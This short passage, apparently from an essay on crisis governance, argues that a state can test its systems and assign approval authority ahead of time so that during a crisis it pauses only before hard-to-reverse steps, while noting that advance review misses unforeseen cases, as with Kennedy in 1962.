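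A state can do much of the slow work before a crisis by testing its systems and deciding who may approve which actions. During the crisis, it can then pause only before steps that are hard to reverse. But advance review can't cover a case that nobody foresaw, and extra time can be valuable even when deterrence is at stake, as it was for Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.
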